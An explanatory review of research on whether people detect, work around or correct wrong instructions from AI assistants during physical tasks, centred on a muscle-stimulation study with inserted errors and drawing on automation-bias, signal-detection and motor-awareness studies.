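# Do people notice wrong AI instructions while physically carrying them out?

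## What it means to detect, work around and correct a wrong instruction

AI assistants now guide people through physical tasks such as opening a container, running equipment or finding their way along a street. Some speak, some overlay text and arrows on the user's view, and some move the user's arm. When an instruction is wrong, the person may notice and stop, correct it without comment, ask for a new one, or carry on. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long examined such choices among pilots and others who monitor instruments. Experiments in which people physically carry out wrong instructions are newer and much rarer.

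*Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an assistant that helps people handle objects through electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), which uses small currents through the skin to contract muscles and move the body. The user asks for help aloud, glasses with a camera supply a picture, and a language model turns both into a sequence of contractions. One example, chosen to show a failure, is a pill bottle with a child-proof cap, which comes off only when someone presses it down while turning it. The first sequence squeezed the user's fingers around the cap and turned it without pushing down, so the cap stayed on. The user told the assistant and asked for something different, and the next sequence, a push with a turn, opened the bottle.

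### Where a person can catch the error

The user caught this error after the movement, when she saw that the cap was still on the bottle, but she could have caught it sooner. Before any current flows, the system reads a short plan aloud and waits for the user to confirm it. Someone who knew how child-proof caps work might have objected that the plan left out the push. Vague wording makes such errors harder to catch at this stage; the preview for another task, opening a window, was only "I will move fingers and arm". Once the movement starts, the user may feel the cap turn without lifting, and she can stop the stimulation by voice or by moving against it.

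In some tasks, the user never discovers the error. A spray can releases paint even if nobody has shaken it, so a user whose assistant leaves out the instruction to shake it may finish the job without suspecting a mistake.

Psychologists arrived at a similar list by studying the errors people make unaided. Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, analysed how people had discovered nearly 600 slips and mistakes collected in a diary study. They had noticed them from the action itself, from its outcome, or from a "limiting function", a physical block such as a lock that will not turn for the wrong key. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, review this work and add the case where another person points out the error.

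The same review distinguishes slips from mistakes, which helps to explain why a wrong instruction can be hard to notice while carrying it out. In a slip, the plan is right but the action departs from it, as when someone making coffee pours milk into the machine instead of water. The person can notice the error from the action itself, because it isn't what they meant to do. In a mistake, the plan is wrong and the person carries it out correctly, so the action matches their intention and nothing seems wrong until the outcome appears. A person who faithfully follows a wrong instruction is in much the same position, except that the plan came from outside, so they can compare it with what they already know before they move.

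Catching an error from its outcome also has four conditions, according to Blavier and colleagues. The person must expect a particular result, be able to perceive the effect, pay attention to it, and connect the surprise with what they did. The bottle example easily meets all four, but someone who under-tightens a bolt may not notice the error, because the bolt looks much like a tight one.

### Which assistants give physical instructions

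How many of these chances a user gets depends partly on the device. A phone app delivers words, and the user decides whether to act on them. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people who question an app about what its camera shows, quotes a participant who used her cane and her own problem-solving to work out whether the app had been right. Smart glasses offer the same kind of help and leave the hands free. In *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) list twelve representative products with release dates from September 2023 to June 2026, and describe uses from healthcare to industrial support. Six of the twelve have no display, so their wearers hear an instruction but have no picture to compare with the object.

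In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) had people operate a juice-mixing rig while wearing an augmented reality (AR) headset, which displays text and images over the real scene. Wearers could see the assistant's answers beside a correct manual and compare the two before touching anything.

Devices that act on the body can remove the pause in which a person might question an instruction. *Hand by Hand* (2025) describes a language model that teaches manual operations through muscle stimulation, which both starts and corrects movements. *Whole-Body Motion Guided Reference Generation for Uncertainty-Aware Compliant Assistance* (2026) concerns an exoskeleton, a robotic frame that the user wears. A model generates the frame's upcoming movements from the wearer's recent motion, the frame's sensor readings and a description of the task. If that description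 were wrong, the wearer might feel the error as a force on the joints, without first getting a sentence to question. Ho and colleagues' system has a spoken preview, but they switched it off for their user study to observe reactions to the stimulation alone, so participants could catch an error only by feeling it or seeing its result.

### Noticing, refusing and finishing

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on studies of automated decision aids, describes two kinds of error that can result. People make a commission error when they do something wrong because the machine directed it, either without checking other information or despite it. They make an omission error when they fail to do something needed because the machine didn't prompt them.

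The bottle error is hard to classify as either type. Turning the cap is right and only the push is missing, so a user who keeps turning has, strictly speaking, made an omission error. If the assistant had told the user to pull a lever that should stay where it is, obeying would clearly be a commission error. Rejc deliberately put wrong instructions into the headset's guidance (inserted errors) and counts each one that a participant followed as a commission error. That convention is easier to apply to physical tasks, because "turn without pressing" counts as a single wrong instruction and the researcher only has to judge whether the person carried it out.

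Detection means recognising that an instruction is wrong, before or after acting on it, even without knowing what is wrong with it. Blavier and colleagues, following earlier work by Sellen and Norman, separate detecting an error from identifying it and from recovering from it. The user with the bottle detected a failure when the cap stayed on, but she had not identified the missing push, since she asked only for another approach. She recovered by re-prompting, which means asking the system for a new or corrected instruction. If she had instead pressed the cap down herself while the current turned her wrist, that would have been a workaround, which means finishing the task by ignoring, changing or adding to a wrong instruction without asking again. A log of users' requests records re-prompts but not workarounds, so an error count based on it would miss the errors that users worked around.

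Studies often use one measurement for three things: whether the person noticed the error, whether they refused to act on it, and whether they finished the task. Any of these can occur without the others.

A person can notice that an instruction is wrong and still follow it. When Rejc scored the headset study, the commission errors included cases where a participant had checked the instruction against the correct manual and followed it anyway. People may do this for reasons that have little to do with whether they believe the instruction. In *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues (2026) gave people conflicting guidance from virtual agents in mixed reality. They suggest that compliance there may reflect quick prioritising under time pressure.

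A person can also succeed without noticing. In the user study by Ho and colleagues, the researchers inserted a meaningless elbow movement as an error, and one participant took it for a cue to look through a camera's viewfinder. Five others spray-painted the paper but never reported understanding that the can needed shaking. The researchers scored those five as failures, but they would have counted as successes if only the finished job had been scored.

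The two studies also differ on when a participant must catch the error. Suppose a participant turns the cap as directed, sees that it has not opened, and re-prompts. Ho and colleagues count this as a detected error. Under the rule Rejc uses, it would count as overreliance, because a participant avoids a commission error only by correcting the instruction before acting. Both rules are reasonable. With a pill bottle, catching the error after acting is nearly as good as catching it before, but with a cut or a chemical addition it may be useless. Percentages from the two studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

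### The overreliance rate and false alarms

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour. Trust is a state of mind, and a person's answers to a questionnaire about trust do not show what their hands did. The behavioural measure that Rejc uses is a simple fraction:

overreliance rate = wrong instructions followed ÷ wrong instructions given

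If 10 users each receive 3 wrong steps and together follow 12 of the 30, the overreliance rate is 12/30, or 40%.

The fraction doesn't account for what the person would have done alone. Someone who has never met a child-proof cap would probably turn it without pressing anyway, in which case the wrong instruction changed nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a measure from studies of on-screen advice that addresses this. Researchers record the person's own answer first, then count how often the advice changes it. In a physical task, the equivalent would be letting people try the object before the assistant helps, which also teaches them how it works.

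Following a wrong instruction does not prove automation bias. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, cite an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999%. It is sensible for an uncertain person to follow the system, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. A person shows automation bias only if they had better evidence available and gave it too little weight.

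The overreliance rate has a larger gap, which is that it ignores correct instructions. A user who rejects everything scores a perfect 0% and gets no help at all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that covers both sides: people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and then act on the difference. That gives four possible results, which Passi and colleagues set out as a grid. In the terms used for physical instructions, it looks like this:

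| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction is correct | Useful help | False alarm |
| Instruction is wrong | Overreliance | Error caught |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, explains why both rows matter. It separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong instructions from right ones) from their response threshold (how much doubt they need before they reject an instruction). The person has become a better judge only if their sensitivity has improved.

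Suppose users catch 60% of wrong instructions and reject 5% of correct ones. After a warning that the assistant makes errors, they catch 80% and reject 15%. The overreliance rate has halved, from 40% to 20%. But the usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is about 1.9 both before and after the warning. It is the distance between the two rates once each is converted to a position on a normal curve. The users have lowered their threshold and reject more instructions, both wrong and correct. If 100 out of 2,000 instructions are wrong, the warning produces 20 extra catches and 190 extra false alarms. That may be a good exchange when a wrong step can injure someone and a false alarm takes a few seconds, but it is a poor one if people tire of the interruptions and stop using the assistant.

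Some experiments can barely measure how often people reject correct instructions. In the study by Ho and colleagues, five of the six tasks began with a wrong set of instructions, so participants had few chances to reject a correct set.

The grid also has no category for instructions that are partly right. Passi and colleagues point out that the output of generative AI is often partly correct. In the bottle example, the grip and the turn are right, but the push is missing. A user who keeps the grip and the turn and adds a push has neither accepted nor rejected the instruction. Ibrahim and colleagues propose scoring acceptance component by component. For manual tasks, that would mean recording which movements a person kept, dropped or added, which would reveal workarounds that an accept-or-reject score misses.

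### How small miss rates add up

Physical tasks usually have many steps, so a person who catches most wrong instructions can still miss at least one during a long task. Suppose a task contains three wrong steps and a person has an 80% chance of catching each. If the catches are independent, the person misses at least one wrong step in 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of runs. With ten wrong steps, this rises to 89%. To catch all three in 95% of runs, the person would have to catch each one about 98% of the time.

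Treating catches as independent is a strong assumption. With three wrong steps per run and an 80% detection rate, an error gets through in only 20% of runs if the same people miss every wrong step and everyone else catches them all. If no run contains two misses, the figure rises to 60%. Real groups can differ substantially from the independent case. In the headset study by Rejc, the 18 participants followed 21 of 54 wrong steps, or 39%. If each wrong step had independently had a 39% chance of being followed, about four people would have followed none and one would have followed all three. In fact, seven followed none and four followed all three.

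## Why acting with the body might reveal an error or hide it

The main reason to expect people to catch wrong physical instructions more often than wrong text is that they can check the instruction against the object in front of them. If someone follows an instruction for opening a jar and the lid stays shut, they learn within a second or two that something is wrong, without looking anything up. Someone who reads a wrong answer from a chatbot may have nothing at hand to compare it with.

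Acting with the body might also hide an error, because manual work occupies the hands and eyes that a person would use for checking, some results appear too late to help, and people notice little about how they move.

### How the brain compares predicted and felt movement

Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, describe how the nervous system controls a movement and which parts of the process reach awareness. Applied to someone opening a jar, their model has five steps:

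1. The person has a goal, which is to turn the lid until it comes off.
2. An inverse model, a process in the nervous system, works back from the goal to the commands that the muscles need.
3. A copy of those commands goes to a forward model, which predicts where the hand will end up. If the prediction doesn't fit the goal, the nervous system adjusts the commands before any feedback has arrived from the hand.
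4. The forward model also predicts what the movement will feel like, and the nervous system compares this prediction with the sensations that follow.
5. Where the two match, the brain damps the sensation as a product of the person's own movement. A mismatch points to something outside, such as a stuck lid or a push from someone else.

This comparison may also underlie the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling one's own movements. *Motor equivalence in motor awareness* (Fasola, Betka and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison as a possible mechanism for telling one's own actions from those of other people or from events in the surroundings.

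Under this model, acting with the body should reveal some errors better than others. For example, when someone follows an instruction to turn a child-proof cap without pressing it, the hand moves exactly as predicted, and the only mismatch is that the cap doesn't lift.

When electrical muscle stimulation contracts a muscle, the brain has sent no command, so the forward model has no copy from which to predict the movement. On this model, a stimulated movement should feel foreign whether it is right or wrong, so that feeling is a poor guide to whether the instruction was correct. The feeling also doesn't always appear. In *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and report that people's sense of control depends on how well timed and predictable a system's actions are, and on how well they fit what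 the person intends. Even a subtle movement driven by the system can change whether people attribute the action to themselves or to the system. A wrong movement that happens when the user expects it might therefore feel like the user's own.

### Corrections that people make without noticing

People are unaware of most of this process. Someone who picks up a cup knows they want to lift it, but not how they adjust their grip. Blakemore and colleagues argue that people don't notice even fairly large mismatches as long as they achieve their goal.

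Their main evidence comes from Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*. Thirteen people drew lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed a computer's version of the line in its place. In normal trials the two lines matched. In the others the computer tilted the visible line to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, so a person could make it look straight only by drawing at an angle in the opposite direction. (On a 20-centimetre line, 10 degrees shifts the end by about 3.5 centimetres.)

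The participants consistently made this correction. But when the researchers asked after each trial which way the hand had moved, participants grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the thirteen misjudged the direction. In a second session, they closed their eyes and drew the direction they had felt, and again did poorly, so the errors were not only due to difficulty in putting a movement into words.

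In an experiment described by Blakemore and colleagues, participants moved a robotic arm with the left hand, and a second arm brushed a piece of foam across the right palm. The researchers secretly added a timing error, delaying the brush by up to 300 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more ticklish the touch felt, yet no participant noticed any delay.

Later experiments suggest how large a distortion has to be before people notice it. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, Kannape, Barré and colleagues (2014) had 14 adults walk towards a virtual target while a life-size figure on a screen copied their movements. In about three-quarters of trials, the computer turned the figure's path to one side. Participants accepted the path as their own in 96% of unaltered trials, 92% of those with a 5-degree turn, 74% at 10 degrees,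 47% at 15 and 7% at 30. Fasola and colleagues found higher thresholds. Their participants were as likely to accept a deviation as to reject it at about 27 degrees when steering with a joystick and about 22 degrees when steering by leaning.

Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, dispute the idea that people monitor their movements so poorly. Thirty-one people steered a cursor with a joystick, reported whether the computer had bent its path, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They detected 67% of the deviations and wrongly reported one in 17% of normal trials. The researchers kept adjusting the angle, which averaged about 20 degrees, to hold the detection rate near 71%, so the rate itself means little. But when participants missed a deviation, their confidence averaged 3.7, against 4.6 when they correctly reported that there was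 none, and it fell further the more the cursor had strayed. They also did better than the 42% that the researchers estimated the visible cursor error alone would allow, perhaps because they could feel how their hand was moving. So a person who reports no error may still have some doubt, which a yes-or-no question would not reveal.

These experiments also made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use, since deviations were common and the researchers asked about them after every trial. In *Exploring the time window for causal inference*, the researchers rotated a cursor's path by up to 17.5 degrees without telling participants, and none reported noticing it in an interview afterwards. In *Conscious awareness of a visuo-proprioceptive mismatch*, the seen and felt positions of a hand gradually drifted 70 millimetres apart, and people were unlikely to become aware of it unprompted.

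The closest practical case is an augmented reality headset that draws a drilling guide a few degrees off. The wearer may line the drill up with the guide and never notice that their hand is at the wrong angle. Most wrong instructions are different, because someone who pulls the wrong lever knows which lever they pulled. Still, these experiments suggest that people pay little attention to how they reached a result once it looks right, and a wrong instruction can also produce such a result.

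### Divided attention and misplaced trust

Manual work also makes checking harder. Someone holding a pipe in place with one hand and using a wrench with the other has to let go of one before opening a manual. Mental work may interfere too, though the evidence on awareness of movement is mixed. The walkers in the study by Kannape and colleagues accepted more of the 10- and 15-degree deviations when they counted backwards in sevens. Fasola and colleagues gave their participants a colour-word task and found no such harm; if anything, participants became slightly more sensitive to deviations.

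Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain automation bias mainly through attention. They link it to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. Complacency appears when people are doing several things at once and a manual task competes with the automated one for their attention. On this account, a person may look straight at the evidence of an error without taking it in. Following physical instructions nearly always involves a manual task, so it tends to create the conditions for complacency.

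*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance unless something else, such as a lack of time, prevents it. One of the paper's examples of misplaced reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

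Lee and See want people's trust in a system to match what it can do, and they describe several ways it can fail to match. Trust may be too high or too low (poor calibration). It may hardly change when the system gets much better or worse (poor resolution). Or it may extend to the whole system when only some of its functions deserve it (low specificity). For example, an assistant might be excellent at naming the parts of a bicycle but poor at saying how tightly to fasten them. A user whose trust has low specificity would see it name ten parts correctly and then believe its instructions for tightening the bolts.

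The accounts overlap, since Lee and See accept that workload also affects reliance. But they lead to different expectations in at least two cases:

| Change to the situation | If attention matters most | If trust matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The user gets a harder manual task, and the assistant's record stays the same | Users miss more errors | Little changes, because users trust the assistant as much as before |
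| The user hears that the assistant makes mistakes, and the manual task stays the same | Little changes, because users are as busy as before | Users reject more wrong instructions |

In signal detection theory, a loss of trust should mainly lower the user's threshold for rejecting an instruction, while freeing the user's attention should improve their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell wrong instructions from correct ones.

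One result counts against the idea that trusting people miss more errors. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The automation's reliability was constant in this condition. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

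### When a check is worth its cost

A person may also skip a check for a good reason, which is that it would cost more than it saves. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L × q > c

Here p is the chance that the instruction is wrong, L is the loss from following a wrong instruction, q is the chance that the check catches the error in time, and c is the time and effort the check takes. Suppose 2% of instructions are wrong, a wrong one wastes 30 minutes, and a check catches 80% of errors. The check then saves an average of 0.02 × 30 × 0.8 = 0.48 minutes, or about 29 seconds. If only 0.2% of instructions are wrong, it saves about 3 seconds. Most people would need longer than that to put down a tool and find the right page of a manual.

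Busy hands raise c, while unfamiliarity with the task or a vague instruction lowers q. Late results can raise L, since someone who discovers a mistake in step 3 only at step 20 may have to undo everything in between. The inequality also shows why the physical world helps so much. Trying the cap is itself a check that takes almost no effort and is very likely to reveal the error. When a step is quick and reversible, it is often sensible to act first and watch what happens.

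Checking becomes less worthwhile as assistants make fewer errors. If each check takes 10 seconds and the other figures stay as above, users who check only when it is worthwhile will do so at a 2% error rate but stop once the rate falls below about 0.7%.

| Wrong instructions | Value of a check | Do users check? | Errors that get through, per 1,000 instructions | Average time lost per instruction, including checks |
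|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28.8 seconds | Yes | 4 | 17.2 seconds |
| 0.5% | 7.2 seconds | No | 5 | 9 seconds |
| 0.2% | 2.9 seconds | No | 2 | 3.6 seconds |

The assistant with a 0.5% error rate makes a quarter as many errors as the one at 2%, yet more of them get past users. Users are still better off because they save the time they had spent checking. This trade-off is acceptable when every error wastes 30 minutes. It becomes dangerous if a few errors cause injuries and users stop checking those steps too. If a wrong step would waste eight hours, spending up to about 46 seconds on a check is worthwhile even at a 0.2% error rate.

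### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The calculation assumes that users know the error rate, but they have to estimate it from experience. After 100 instructions, about 82% of users will have received no wrong ones if the error rate is 0.2%, and about 13% if it is 2%. Users can also count only the errors they discover. Someone who never learned that a spray can needed shaking will remember the assistant's advice as correct. The errors that are hardest to notice therefore make the assistant seem more reliable than it is, which gives users less reason to look for them.

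Studies of automation fit this pattern. People who work with a highly reliable system for a long time tend to check it less, which researchers call learned carelessness. Complacency falls sharply when the system's reliability varies instead of staying constant, perhaps because the bad spells remind people that it can fail. Even people who are actively looking for something, such as weapons in luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the inequality, q falls along with p, so a check on a very reliable assistant is less likely to be needed and also less likely to work.

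This evidence comes from monitoring and search tasks and may not fully apply to manual work. A luggage screener who misses a weapon gets no sign of the mistake, whereas a person trying to open a jar can see that it is still closed. Experiments that insert many errors, as Ho and colleagues did, cannot settle the question, because participants soon have reason to expect more errors.

Experience might also make errors harder to notice. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* reports that after people practised reaching with inaccurate visual feedback, an error had to be larger before they noticed it. If the same holds for assistants, a user who gets used to slightly inaccurate guidance may come to accept larger inaccuracies as normal.

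### What experiments should find

If this reasoning is right, people should notice more errors when they can perceive the results of their actions immediately. A researcher could test this by giving people an instruction that has them stop tightening a bolt too soon. Half would use an ordinary wrench, and half a torque wrench that clicks at the correct tightness. More people with the torque wrench should catch the error, because they would stop without having heard a click.

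Prior knowledge should also help people notice errors sooner. People who have opened a child-proof bottle before should object when they hear the wrong instructions, while newcomers should find out when the cap doesn't open. A study that counts errors caught at any time could miss this difference, since both groups may end up opening the bottle.

People should notice fewer errors when the errors are plausible. More people should miss the error in "turn the cap" than in "shake the cap", even though neither opens the bottle. People should also notice fewer errors when the result comes late, and those who do notice a late result should find it harder to say which step caused it.

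The effect of rarity is harder to test, because if one instruction in 50 is wrong, each participant has to carry out 150 steps to encounter three errors. Rare errors should go unnoticed much more often than common ones when a person has to decide to check, as with a bolt that looks tight, but rarity should make little difference when the object itself makes the error obvious, as a closed bottle does.

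## Experiments in which a machine moves or steers the body

Ho and colleagues come closest to testing these predictions with a machine that moves the user. They deliberately gave 12 people wrong muscle movements and recorded what each person did next. Two related lines of research help interpret their results. In one, a powered brace briefly moves the arm in the wrong direction. In the other, a motorised steering wheel pulls drivers towards an obstacle, or away from one they cannot see.

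### From a spoken request to a muscle movement

The system can go wrong at several stages, and the way it works determines which mistakes reach the user. Suppose a visitor to Germany asks for help with a tilt-turn window, which tips inwards at the top only when its handle points straight up. The system works through six steps:

1. The glasses capture the request and a picture of the window, and the system adds the user's location. Separate software tracks the hands and recognises objects, because a language model may assume that the right hand is holding something when it is the left.
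2. A language model, GPT-4.1, turns this information into a short tutorial, which here amounts to turning the handle up and pulling.
3. A motion-tracking suit supplies the user's posture, which the system converts into phrases such as "palm up". The model uses them to rewrite the tutorial as movements of particular limbs.
4. The model matches each movement to entries in a library of movements that electrical stimulation can produce.
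5. Fixed rules check the result against the limits of human joints. Turning the handle from bottom to top takes 180 degrees, which is more than a wrist can manage, so the rules share the rotation with the elbow and shoulder.
6. The suit stimulates the muscles. After each movement the system takes a photograph, and the model decides whether to go on, skip a step or repeat one, up to five times.

The rules in step 5 block movements that a body cannot make. They include nothing about objects, so they allow a movement that is harmless to the wrist but wrong for the bottle. The photographs may show that the cap is still on, but repeating the same turn five times will not remove it. A person can therefore catch most of the remaining errors only by knowing the object or seeing what happens to it.

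Ho and colleagues compared the system's output on 12 tasks with sequences that three of them had written by hand. A perfect match would score 0. Each missing movement added 6 points and each extra one added 1, with further penalties for using the wrong limb or joint. The full system averaged 15.4, against 45.6 for GPT-4.1 with little help, but never exactly matched the handwritten sequences. Different movements can open the same window, so the scores do not show what share of instructions would fail in use. Some differences clearly mattered, though. When the researchers withheld the camera picture, the instructions for a disposable camera left out winding the film before pressing the shutter.

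### The participants and the inserted errors

The researchers modelled the errors in their user study on mistakes of this kind. The 12 participants were all right-handed and averaged 25 years old. Each wore camera glasses and 26 electrodes, including some over muscles that no task required, so that participants could not guess the movements from the electrodes' positions. They did six tasks in random order, thought aloud throughout, and rated how well they understood each task's steps.

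The researchers had generated all the movements in advance. When a participant said "EMS, help me", an experimenter triggered the stored sequence. This kept speech-recognition errors out of the results and spared participants the system's usual wait of about 24 seconds. Participants could also ask the system to repeat a movement, slow down or stop. In five of the tasks, the first sequence was wrong, and participants received the correct one only after asking the system to "think again".

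| Task | Inserted error | Participants who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Open a child-proof pill bottle | The hand turned the cap without pushing it | 11 of 12 |
| Move nails with a magnetic sweeper | The hand pulled the release lever before picking up any nails | 12 of 12 |
| Take two pictures with a disposable camera | The elbow made unrelated movements | 12 of 12 |
| Take the pit out of an avocado with a special tool | The neck turned instead of the hand | 12 of 12 |
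| Paint with a spray can | The left hand shook while the right held the can | 7 of 12 |
| Open a tilt-turn window | None | 12 of 12 |

Participants succeeded in 66 of the 72 trials (92%), including 54 of the 60 that began with an error (90%). The successes include trials in which someone asked for a new sequence and received the right one, so these rates measure how often people recovered when they could request a correct answer. Recovering in this way is much easier than noticing every error before acting on it.

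The paper also reports that participants recovered without re-prompting in 28% of cases and by re-prompting in 65%, but it is unclear what these are percentages of. If the base is all 60 trials with an error, they correspond to 17 and 39 trials, two more in total than the 54 (90%) that succeeded. If the base is the 54 successes, they correspond to 15 and 35, which leaves four unexplained. On either reading, people asked again more than twice as often as they worked around the error.

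### How people recovered

Some participants worked around an error by adding a movement. When the stimulation made one of them pull the sweeper's handle and no nails stuck, she also released the handle and used that to figure out the mechanism. Others kept the correct steps and dropped the rest. After the camera task, one participant understood the steps of turning the dial and clicking, but could not say why the system had also moved the camera. In the spray-can task, one participant felt the shaking in the left hand, realised it belonged in the right, and moved it there.

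Four participants found a meaning in an error and completed the task without detecting it. One was the person who took the elbow movement for a cue to use the viewfinder. Another thought the movement might be for "checking something", and a third took it to mean putting the camera down and then back. The workarounds therefore include both caught and missed errors, and the paper doesn't give the number of each, so readers can't calculate a detection rate from it.

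The participants who re-prompted noticed errors at different times. Seven let the movement finish at least once, saw that it had failed, and asked the system to think again. One of them let the stimulation turn the cap of the pill bottle and re-prompted when the bottle stayed shut. Eight participants objected at least once as soon as they felt something illogical. In the camera task, one asked the system to repeat its second step, decided that it made "no sense", and re-prompted. Another questioned the sweeper's pull as soon as it began. Four participants did both in different trials. The paper lists who responded in each way but doesn't count the trials, so we can't tell from it which response was more common.

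Participants also put a lot of effort into examining the movements, each asking for a repeat about 15 times on average over the whole session and for a repeat of a single step another seven times. Some of this was curiosity, as when one participant opened the window successfully, then closed it and had the system open it again. The researchers found no significant relationship between the number of commands in a task and how well people understood it, but they print a p-value of 4.42, which is impossible because a p-value cannot exceed 1.

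Even the correct sequences were incomplete, which may have prepared people to fill gaps. Muscle stimulation could not aim a tool, so all 12 participants aimed for themselves. Three added force, two of them after finding that the avocado pit needed a harder push than the stimulation had shown. Guruvugari, Nith and Lopes (2026), in *Modeling Perceived Force of Electrical Muscle Stimulation*, confirm that such systems demonstrate force poorly. They modelled how people recall a demonstrated force and adjusted the stimulation to compensate, which improved median recall by about 35%. None of the five inserted errors was an error in force, such as tightening a bolt too gently, which would be hard to distinguish from this ordinary imprecision.

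### Why the spray can was different

Five of the six failures came from the spray-can task. In the other four tasks with errors, participants succeeded in 47 of 48 trials. In the remaining trial, the participant could not open the pill bottle even after feeling the correct movements. They may have lacked the force or technique, since the stimulation is often too weak to open the cap by itself.

The likely explanation is that an unshaken can still paints, whereas a closed bottle or a pile of nails on the table shows that a step is missing. This fits the prediction that people catch more errors when they can see the result, but the support is weak because each type of error appeared in only one task. Having the wrong hand move could have confused people whatever they were holding. A success rate of 7 in 12 participants is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 85%.

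One of the five noticed that the stimulated left hand was just "shifting the paper around", was fairly sure that this was wrong, and asked the system to think again. The new sequence should have shaken the correct hand, but the participant never reported understanding that the can needed shaking. The researchers relied on what people said aloud, so a participant who understood but didn't mention it would also have counted as a failure.

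An earlier experiment suggests that people have little trouble understanding a correct instruction to shake. Lopes, Jonell and Baudisch (2015), in *Affordance++*, built a muscle-stimulation system with fixed movements for six objects, and Ho and colleagues closely followed the design of its user study. All 12 participants in the 2015 study shook the spray can, and ten said they did so because of the stimulation and would otherwise have forgotten. In Ho and colleagues' study, a wrong first instruction may have led some participants to dismiss shaking altogether, even when it was the correct action. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different equipment and scored the task differently.

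Lopes and colleagues measured how well people interpret a movement that has no obvious purpose, though they did not insert errors. They handed participants a blank white cube, stimulated one of six movements, and asked what the cube "wanted" them to do. Participants named the movement correctly in 76% of trials. Everyone recognised being repelled from the cube and raising it. Three-quarters recognised shaking and rotating, 58% dropping, and half squeezing. For four participants, the current meant to make them squeeze also turned the wrist, and some described the movement as a twist because they had no way of knowing that the turn was accidental.

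People in that study often spoke as though the object had intentions, saying things like "the tool told me to pull". People who assume a movement has a purpose tend to look for one, which may be why four of the later participants explained an error instead of objecting to it. In a real task, the object usually narrows the possibilities, as it did when the sweeper's nails failed to stick.

Lopes and colleagues found that some people expect the sweeper's lever to pick up the nails, when it actually releases them. The inserted error of pulling the lever first was therefore one that people also make on their own. All 12 participants in the later study still moved the nails, presumably because the nails stayed where they were until someone used the tool correctly. A plausible error may do little harm when people can see that the action hasn't worked.

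### Does feeling the movement make errors easier to notice?

Ho and colleagues conclude that moving participants' bodies made errors easier to detect. They cite the 65% of trials in which people re-prompted and then succeeded. They also quote a participant who said that the "body's intuitions help notice errors right away", whereas people have to read a text instruction and sometimes look up whether it is true. A news release from the team's university, the University of Chicago, also compares moving the body with watching a video.

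The experiment cannot support either comparison because no participant received the same errors as text, speech or video. The paper leaves that comparison to future research. The participant's remark is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that person was one of the five who painted without reporting that the can needed shaking.

The design made errors easier to catch than they would be in a kitchen or workshop. Participants soon had reason to expect errors, the command "think again" implied that the first attempt might be wrong, and thinking aloud encouraged people to examine each movement. Re-prompting was also quick because the stored sequences started without delay. Someone using the working system would wait about 24 seconds for each new attempt and might settle for the first one.

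The effect of the low stakes is harder to judge. The worst outcomes were an unopened bottle and a badly painted sheet of paper, so participants could safely let a doubtful movement continue and see what happened, which probably helped them discover errors. But people might inspect an instruction more closely if following it could injure them.

The largest gap is that the paper does not report false alarms, even for the window task. Someone who ignored the movements and said "think again" after every first attempt would have caught all five errors and raised just one false alarm. A fairer test would deliver the same errors to one group by stimulation and to another by speech, with most instructions correct in both groups.

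### A brace that reverses direction

Kueper, Chari and colleagues (2023), in *EEG & EMG dataset for the detection of errors*, recorded brain and muscle activity that could help engineers build devices that detect their own errors. Eight students wore an orthosis, a motorised brace, on the right arm. They started each movement by pushing slightly in the intended direction, then relaxed while the brace bent or straightened the elbow. In a fifth of the movements, the brace reversed for a quarter of a second before carrying on. The researchers let the students feel some reversals in advance and asked them to squeeze a ball with the left hand whenever they noticed one. They also counted false alarms, when a student squeezed the ball without a reversal.

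The students squeezed the ball for 471 of 480 reversals, or 98%. They also squeezed it during five of about 1,920 normal movements. These rates give a sensitivity, d′, of about 4.9, which is near-perfect discrimination. The median response came 0.72 seconds after the reversal began, and individual students' medians ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 seconds. Some of the nine misses may have been errors that students felt but forgot to report, because the researchers had told them to carry on if that happened.

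This is the strongest evidence that people can feel a machine move them wrongly, but the conditions were close to ideal for noticing errors. The students were rested, had practised, had no other task, and stood still looking at a cross on the wall. Every reversal in a given direction occurred at almost the same elbow angle, so the students could learn when to pay attention.

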